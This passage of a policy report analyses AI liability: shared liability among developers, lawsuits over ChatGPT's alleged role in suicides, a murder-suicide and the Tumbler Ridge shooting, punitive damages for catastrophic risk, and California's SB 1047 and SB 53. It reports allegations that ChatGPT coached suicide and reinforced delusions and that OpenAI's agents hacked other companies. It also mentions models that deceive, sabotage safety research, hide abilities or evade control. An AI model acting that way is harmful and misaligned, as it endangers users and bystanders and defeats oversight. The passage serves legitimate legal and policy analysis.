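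The imaginary developer from earlier, worth $5 billion and capable of a $20 billion accident, shows how this might work. Under strict liability, its $10 million safeguard was worth only $5 million a year to it. If it had four rivals of the same size and riskiness, each rival would owe a quarter of the unpaid $15 billion, or $3.75 billion, after an accident. The safeguard would remove a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of that bill, so it is worth $3.75 million a year to each rival and $15 million to all four. Adding the developer's own $5 million gives $20 million a year, which equals the expected harm the safeguard prevents.

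The rivals now have a reason to make the developer install it. If each contributed $1.25 million a year, the developer would break even and each rival would gain $2.5 million. No rival would cover the developer's $5 million shortfall alone, because the safeguard would save it only $3.75 million. At least two would have to cooperate, and each would prefer the others to pay. Cooperation is easier among five AI companies than in the nuclear scheme. If 94 others shared the same bill, the safeguard would be worth about $160,000 a year to each, and 32 of them would have to contribute to cover the $5 million.

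Rivals can press for a safeguard only if they can tell whether it is in place, and AI companies are secretive about their methods. The way the bill is divided may not encourage safeguards either. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue, which are easy to measure but reflect a developer's size more than its care. A developer that bought every available safeguard would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

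Sharing the bill can also make the developer at fault less careful, as in the nuclear scheme. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make rivals pay only after the developer has lost everything, which preserves its incentive to be careful. He would let rivals pay sooner in some cases, because the bankruptcy of a leading developer might halt valuable safety work or put its technology in worse hands. But lowering the threshold weakens the incentive. If rivals paid for everything above $1 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $1 million a year to the developer. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay, which would restore some of the incentive.

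Companies allowed to supervise one another may use that power to restrict competition. In the example, each rival would save $3.75 million a year if the developer installed the safeguard. If the developer left the market, each would save $7.5 million a year, and the rivals would also gain its customers. A safety agreement that kept the developer out could therefore be more profitable than one that made it safer, and outsiders might not be able to tell the two apart. A mutual run by the leading developers could also restrict competition by refusing to insure a newcomer. Friedman believes that genuine safety agreements would survive American competition law, but proposes an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Given the Three Mile Island settlement, any exemption should probably be limited to named safety practices and give a public authority access to whatever the companies learn about one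 another.

Shared liability also does nothing unless courts hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

### Harm beyond any pool

The five firms in the example could pay at most $25 billion for an accident. Real developers could pay far more, but Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus. A disaster on that scale would probably also wipe out much of the value of the AI companies that were supposed to pay for it. By Trout's figures, all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital to absorb losses. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

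Only a government could cover the part of such a loss that is too large for private insurers, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a public guarantee for it, modelled on Price-Anderson. The guarantee would be harder to run than the nuclear scheme, which covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator. If it were free, developers would gain from the risk while taxpayers carried it, which is also what critics say is wrong with the cap on nuclear liability. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium for insuring them against disasters that no company will cover. Setting the premium would be largely guesswork, but developers would have to pay it every year, before any accident. They could lower it by taking more care if the government could tell careful developers from careless ones.

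## Chatbot lawsuits: liability after harm to users and bystanders

Friedman's plan needs courts to hold AI developers liable. American courts have begun to consider when they should do so, mostly in suits over chatbots, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT. The plaintiffs rely on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people can sue, and on state laws against misleading consumers, so they don't need a special AI law. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, as well as suits from nine American states and British Columbia, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

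### A user's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to tell it about suicidal thoughts. After he took his own life, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death when it should have refused, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. They claim that OpenAI sold a defective product and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, complain of another missing safeguard, because nobody alerted them when he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

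OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. As Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames his "misuse" of the product because its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. It also says that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and had told people close to him, who ignored him. The argument about his history is serious, but the one about the terms is much weaker, because forbidding a distressed child to ask about suicide doesn't protect him if he asks anyway.

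After the parents sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s and introduced parental controls. The company could evidently have taken these precautions earlier, though that doesn't prove they would have saved Raine. OpenAI filed its answer to the suit in November 2025. California's state courts have since combined more than a dozen other suits over ChatGPT.

### Victims who never used ChatGPT

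In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case brought by Soelberg's estate as a duplicate. A federal judge refused in April 2026, because whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm himself is a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm others (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Unlike Soelberg, who chose to use ChatGPT, Adams was a third party and could not be bound by its terms of service.

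The largest group of third parties comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned her account in June 2025 for discussing violence. It had considered telling the police but decided that the account showed no imminent and credible risk. After the ban, she opened a second account.

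Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting accuse OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product and aiding and abetting the shooting. They say the missing safeguards were a call to the police and an effective ban. According to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI's safety staff judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but executives overruled them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police. OpenAI maintains that the shooter's account did not meet its threshold for a report.

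The victims must still show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. A low threshold for reporting would also flag many people who are not planning violence. If 10 in every 100,000 users who discuss violence are planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police after 99,990 people who are not. But if courts awarded damages only when a developer had noticed a threat, they would give developers a reason not to look, unless they also treated the failure to look as negligent.

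The mother of one injured girl first sued in British Columbia but dropped that case. She and the other families then sued in California, where a jury could award far more. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 a person, and that the family of a child who was killed can usually recover nothing in British Columbia. If all 25 injured people received the maximum, OpenAI would pay less than C$12 million for pain and suffering, plus medical costs and lost earnings. The families' American lawyer expects to ask for at least $1 billion. If a team that reviewed threats and contacted the police cost $20 million a year and prevented one such attack every five years, it would save the company about C$2.4 million a year in damages at C$12 million an attack, or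 $200 million a year at $1 billion an attack.

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). British Columbia, which has also sued, argued in November that the case should stay in the United States because the chat logs and the company's internal records are there. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, with narrow exceptions such as advice on making weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

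### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) cites the deaths of Raine and others, and a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six. The gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun and when the student union was busiest. Florida also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

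The complaint has ten counts. Four concern unfair or deceptive business practices, and the others include negligence, strict liability for a defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, and public nuisance, an old legal claim over harm to a whole community. The safeguards that Florida says were missing include adequate testing, age checks and controls that link a child's account to a parent's by default. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the state also alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to release it before a Google product. If true, this is an example of the competitive pressure that Askell and colleagues described.

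Florida has an easier route under consumer law than through the injury claims. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, without having to trace any death to ChatGPT. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The sum therefore depends on how the court counts violations. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. The same count in Florida would cost up to $750 million. Counting each of two million users as a violation would raise the maximum to $20 billion, while counting only 20 misleading advertisements would lower it to $200,000. A developer cannot weigh the penalty against the cost of a safeguard until it knows how a court is likely to count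 violations.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models. Granting the request would turn a suit over past harm into a system for approving new models in advance, run by one judge without a regulator's staff.

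On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection law. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then letting it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and coach people in suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing and that its AI agents hacked other companies. California brought a separate suit over the hacking in November. According to The News' *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, the eight states want penalties, protections for young users and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can guarantee that they will stay aligned with human values. No developer could honestly give that guarantee, so the order would in effect ban OpenAI from developing such models.

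OpenAI points to its age-specific protections and says that any rules should apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the eight suits may predate it, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The suits are at an early stage, but states have won large sums from such suits. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with most states over children's safety.

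### What the plaintiffs have to prove

A product has a design defect when its danger comes from its design and is therefore present in every copy. Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, that the dangers of ChatGPT's design outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. Lawyers classify these claims as strict liability, but comparing one design with another is close to the Hand formula for negligence. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent $10 million of harm a year, cost $3 million to run, and block useful conversations about depression worth $4 million. A design without the filter is then defective, because the filter would prevent $10 million of harm at a total cost of $7 million. If the blocked conversations were worth $8 million, the total cost would be $11 million and the design would not be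 defective.

A maker is liable for failure to warn if it did not tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about. A warning could help parents decide whether a child should use a chatbot, but it would not have helped the pupils in Tumbler Ridge.

Causation is the hardest thing for most plaintiffs to prove. A court usually asks whether the harm would, more likely than not, have been avoided if the defendant had taken proper care. Suppose ten users of a chatbot kill themselves and a filter would have saved three of them, but nobody can tell which three. Each family can show only a 30 per cent chance that the filter would have saved their child, so the developer pays nothing. If the filter would have saved six, all ten families can win. The developer therefore has too little reason to install the weaker filter and too much to install the stronger one. Some courts ask only whether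 the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is easier to prove.

If a criminal caused the harm, the developer can argue that the crime breaks the chain of causation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that this defence usually fails if the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and that AI companies' own warnings about misuse may help plaintiffs. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and states already differ over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

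In three suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has also had to answer the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects the company. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few rulings on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was that it does not unless it is part of a physical object such as a car. The European Union has settled the question with a product liability directive that covers software.

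If American courts classify ChatGPT as a service, the plaintiffs lose the claims for defective design and failure to warn that don't require proof of carelessness. They can still sue for negligence, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to nearly every activity. Consumer protection claims would also survive, at least under Florida's statute, which covers services as well as goods. That may be why the states rely so heavily on consumer law.

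### Frequent harms and rare ones

Ordinary liability is fairly well suited to harms like these. ChatGPT records what it told each user, which is better evidence than most accident victims have. Lawyers are willing to take the cases, and OpenAI can pay. Florida values the company at $850 billion, so even a $1 billion verdict would be only about 0.1 per cent of its value. OpenAI also changed its product before any jury reached a verdict.

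The suits cannot be used to measure how much harm ChatGPT does overall. They describe alleged harms but not how much people use ChatGPT, and a user whom it talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. The suits are also slow. Florida's complaint criticises the testing of GPT-4o, but by the time the state sued, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5.

Rare disasters give courts far fewer cases to act on. The imaginary developer with a 2-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $20 billion accident has a 98 per cent chance of going ten years without one. During those years there would be no victims, chat logs or settlements to make it more careful. Successful lawsuits over frequent harms might even mislead the public, because a developer could respond by making a chatbot gentler with teenagers while spending nothing to keep its models away from people who want to build weapons.

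### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until governments write proper rules, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry finds it harder to influence judges in 50 states than one regulator. The threat of damages also discourages breaches that inspectors would miss. But victims may never learn that AI was involved, harms such as election interference are poorly suited to lawsuits, and most cases settle without setting a precedent. Above all, a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

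Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should play the main role because it deals directly with harms to others that developers would otherwise not pay for. He prefers strict liability, partly because courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Under negligence, a developer need only follow established practice, but strict liability makes it pay for every accident and so gives it a reason to invent better practices. Strict liability now mainly covers defective products and a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and judges rarely add to the list.

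Weil also rejects the nuclear model of capped liability. A cap may be acceptable when regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk. Because courts move slowly, he would have legislatures write the new liability rules and require developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models could be.

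### Paying for the disaster that did not happen

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil proposes charging a developer for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident has revealed that risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. That amount is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, on top of the $100,000.

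The same idea applies to the imaginary developer, which is worth $5 billion. Without its $10 million safeguard, it has a 2-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would leave $15 billion of harm unpaid, so other people bear an average loss of $30 million a year. The safeguard halves that to $15 million. Suppose the developer also has a one-in-ten chance each year of a small accident that reveals the larger danger. If the jury then awarded $30 million in punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay only $3 million a year. The award has to be $300 million to bring the expected payment up to $30 million a year, for the same reason that a fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught.

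With the safeguard in place, the right award after a small accident would be $150 million. The safeguard therefore saves the developer an average of $15 million a year in punitive damages, on top of the $5 million it was already worth to the developer. The $20 million total equals the safeguard's value to society, so the developer buys it.

The size of the award depends heavily on how often small accidents happen.

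| Yearly chance of a revealing small accident | Punitive award needed without the safeguard | Can a $5 billion firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $300 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $3 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 billion | No |

If small, revealing accidents ("warning shots") come less than about once in 170 years, the developer is again unable to pay the damages it would owe. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such accidents are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect that they are. The evidence is thin either way. A model that misbehaves in small ways may give plenty of warning, but there may be no warning before a criminal uses a model to make a weapon.

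Developers might also learn to prevent only the small accidents. Suppose the imaginary developer could spend $5 million a year on a measure that cut the chance of a small accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the award stayed at $300 million, the measure would save the developer $27 million a year. The real safeguard would then be worth only $6.5 million to the developer, so the developer would not buy it. A catastrophe would be as likely as before, with fewer small accidents to warn of it. Courts could prevent this by raising the award to $3 billion when small accidents became rarer, but only if they knew how rare the accidents were. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risk, but again he thinks there is little reason to expect this.

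Setting the probability of the catastrophe is also difficult. In Weil's clinical trial, a jury that believed an expert who put the chance at 0.02 per cent would award $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess beforehand. That is a good answer, but a regulator can often manage with less precision. To require the $10 million safeguard, it needs to know only that the safeguard prevents more than $10 million of expected harm, whereas the size of a punitive award depends on whether the true figure is $20 million or $200 million.

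Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove after an AI accident, and they have been reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victims' losses. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the losses. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but the objection to large multiples is based on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which state law cannot override.

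### Written standards and legal shields

Safety rules set in advance also affect lawsuits. In a negligence case, the court needs some measure of reasonable care, and a written standard is the easiest to use. If a developer breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Ignoring the industry's usual safety practices also counts heavily against a firm. A developer's own documents can be used in a similar way, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs hope to do this with OpenAI's records of its decision not to call the police. This encourages firms to keep their safety promises but, unfortunately, also discourages them from making many.

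Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts tend to treat obeying the rules as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so a jury can still find that a careful firm would have done more. Some people therefore propose a legal shield that would protect developers from some or all lawsuits if they passed an outside audit. The shield would make costs predictable and give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. The proposal resembles Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that compliance should sometimes block a suit.

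Under strict liability, the imaginary developer can expect to lose $10 million a year to lawsuits without the $10 million safeguard. If an audit confirms that the safeguard is in place and the developer receives a shield, it loses nothing to lawsuits. The shield raises the safeguard's value to the developer from $5 million to $10 million, the same as under negligence, but any audit fee would make the safeguard and audit together cost more than they save. A developer that expects few victims to sue would gain even less from the shield.

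The shield also removes a developer's financial reason to do more than the auditors ask. Suppose a further measure costing $2 million a year would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Without the shield, the developer would pay for the measure because it saves $2.5 million a year in expected damages. With the shield, it saves the developer nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may let compliance block lawsuits but urge caution. The case for a shield is weakest where the law makes audits compulsory, because the state then has no need to reward developers for taking part.

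A more cautious version would treat a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could rebut by showing that the developer had hidden a test result or changed the model afterwards. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified, but the FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful. A complete shield could have blocked the families' claims because of that certification, while the cautious version could have let them rebut it by showing that Boeing had not told those officials about the change.

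## California: from required safeguards to published promises

Most of the chatbot lawsuits seek damages after someone has been hurt. California's legislature has passed two bills, both written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, to impose duties on AI developers before harm occurs. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to install safeguards against disaster, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senate Bill 53, which he signed exactly a year later, requires developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. It took effect in January 2026.

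### The bill that required safeguards

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set duties for each stage of a model's development and use.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

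Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

The central duty was to take reasonable care, as in negligence law, but the attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, as well as for one that caused harm. The maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 per cent for any later violation. If the imaginary developer had spent $1 billion on that computing power and skipped its $10 million safeguard, it would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million the first time and $300 million after that. If the state caught one breach in ten,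 the maximum penalty would have cost the developer an average of $10 million for a first breach, the same amount it saved, and $30 million for each later one.

The bill was weaker against a developer that skipped the safeguard if no harm or imminent threat resulted. The attorney general could not have collected that penalty and would mainly have had to ask a court to order compliance. The bill partly addressed the judgment-proof problem by directing courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

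### Hypothetical harms and a veto

The legislature said it was concerned that AI without proper human control might help people make weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. The Assembly passed the bill, whose full name is the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia.

Some AI developers and members of Congress objected that the harms were hypothetical. No AI system had caused anything like them, but that is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. The objection is stronger against the reasonable-care standard, because without past accidents to learn from, a developer could not easily predict how much care a court would consider reasonable. SB 1047 told courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how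 it compared with those of similar developers, but none of these factors was conclusive.

Other critics attacked the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, they argued that a fixed measure of computing power would in time cover routine models and miss smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. The final bill would have partly addressed this by letting a state agency change the number of operations every year. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law.

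Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made the same point and concluded that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any framework should rest on evidence about how AI was developing. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

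Newsom's argument about small models is a reason to widen the bill, and it is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which covers fewer companies. His argument about settings would suit software that screens job applicants, where the danger comes from the use, but not a model that could escape during testing, before it has any users. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, adds that if developers may build such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on their use afterwards. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry, which Newsom did not mention in his veto message.

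### What replaced it

Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around its recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The legislature weakened the bill again before passing it. To satisfy opponents, it dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final amendments, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for further changes.

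The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations. Every developer above it must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. A large developer's reports on new models must also summarise the risk assessments made under the framework and their results.

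| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | Any | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
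| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the framework forbids it |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork, but it also means that a developer with sales of $400 million needs no framework, however dangerous its model. Small firms also have the least to lose if they are sued after a disaster, so the law demands least of the developers that the threat of damages deters least. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass another law. A state department must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, but only the legislature can make them.

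### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

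These conditions leave out most of the harms in the chatbot suits. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had fewer than 50 victims, and the model did none of the three things. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost victims $2 billion but would not be a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

SB 53's definition is also narrower than SB 1047's on cyberattacks. The older bill covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, the model has to carry out the attack without meaningful supervision, so the definition might not cover a city blackout caused by a criminal who directed the model at each step. A developer could then leave that danger out of its framework without breaking the law.

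### A cap of $1 million

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement or fails to report a serious incident owes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the money, not victims, rival companies or the campaign groups that read the documents most closely.

Under Shavell's rule, one such penalty could not make the imaginary developer keep a promise to install its $10 million safeguard, even if punishment were certain. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the state would have to prove more than 100 violations. The Act has no rule for counting them, so a developer that left out the safeguard for a year might have committed one violation, one for each model or one for each day. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10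 million for any model it covered, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The cap is less of a problem when the violation is a failure to publish. If a risk summary takes $200,000 of staff time to prepare, a $1 million penalty makes leaving it out unprofitable when the chance of paying is above one in five, and anyone can see that a document is missing from a website. SB 53 is therefore fairly well equipped to make developers publish their promises, but not to make them keep expensive ones.

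### A standard the developer writes itself

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its published safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim for misleading customers. Now breaking the policy itself violates state law, whether or not anyone relied on it. However, the Act sets no minimum standard for how strong the policy must be. Boeing's employees judged whether the 737 MAX met standards that the government had set, but an AI developer in California both sets the standards and judges whether it has met them.

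A vague framework can satisfy the Act as well as a specific one, and it carries less legal risk. A developer that promises safeguards "where appropriate" probably can't break its promise, because it also decides what is appropriate, whereas a promise to fit a safeguard to every model can be broken. A developer can also withdraw an inconvenient promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken its framework on the first of the month, release a model on the second and tell the public on the thirty-first.

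The case for this arrangement is that nobody in government knows enough to write detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A developer that discovers a new danger can add a test for it within a month, but a legislature might take a year.

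*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. The report leaves California to decide how detailed a company's framework should be, and expects the state to need a stronger system for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

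SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 because it doesn't let a court find a developer's protocol too weak, and it doesn't require a yearly audit. It relies heavily on trusting developers, with little verification. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the gap, since SB 1047 would also have let each developer write its own protocol, and its standard of reasonable care would have become more demanding as the industry's practices improved.

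The remaining provisions mostly protect whistleblowers and require companies to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. Such protection could have helped at Boeing, where at least four employees knew of the ten-second test result. But it does not cover contractors, and an employee can report a breach only if the company's framework promised something definite.

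### The first complaint: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

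OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy but had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable model already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

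SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's policy meant. Every developer would have a reason to write ambiguously if ambiguity worked as a defence, but less reason if courts read unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies.

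OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the release and briefly explaining why. It could then have released the same model with the same safeguards and complied with the law. The complaint is therefore more about honesty than safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly said that the Act sets a low floor. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

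### The second complaint: the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and declared it the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. This may put its more ambitious promises in the document that the state cannot enforce.

The new framework sorts models into three tiers of risk for each of cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no worked-out tiers yet. On 14 September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

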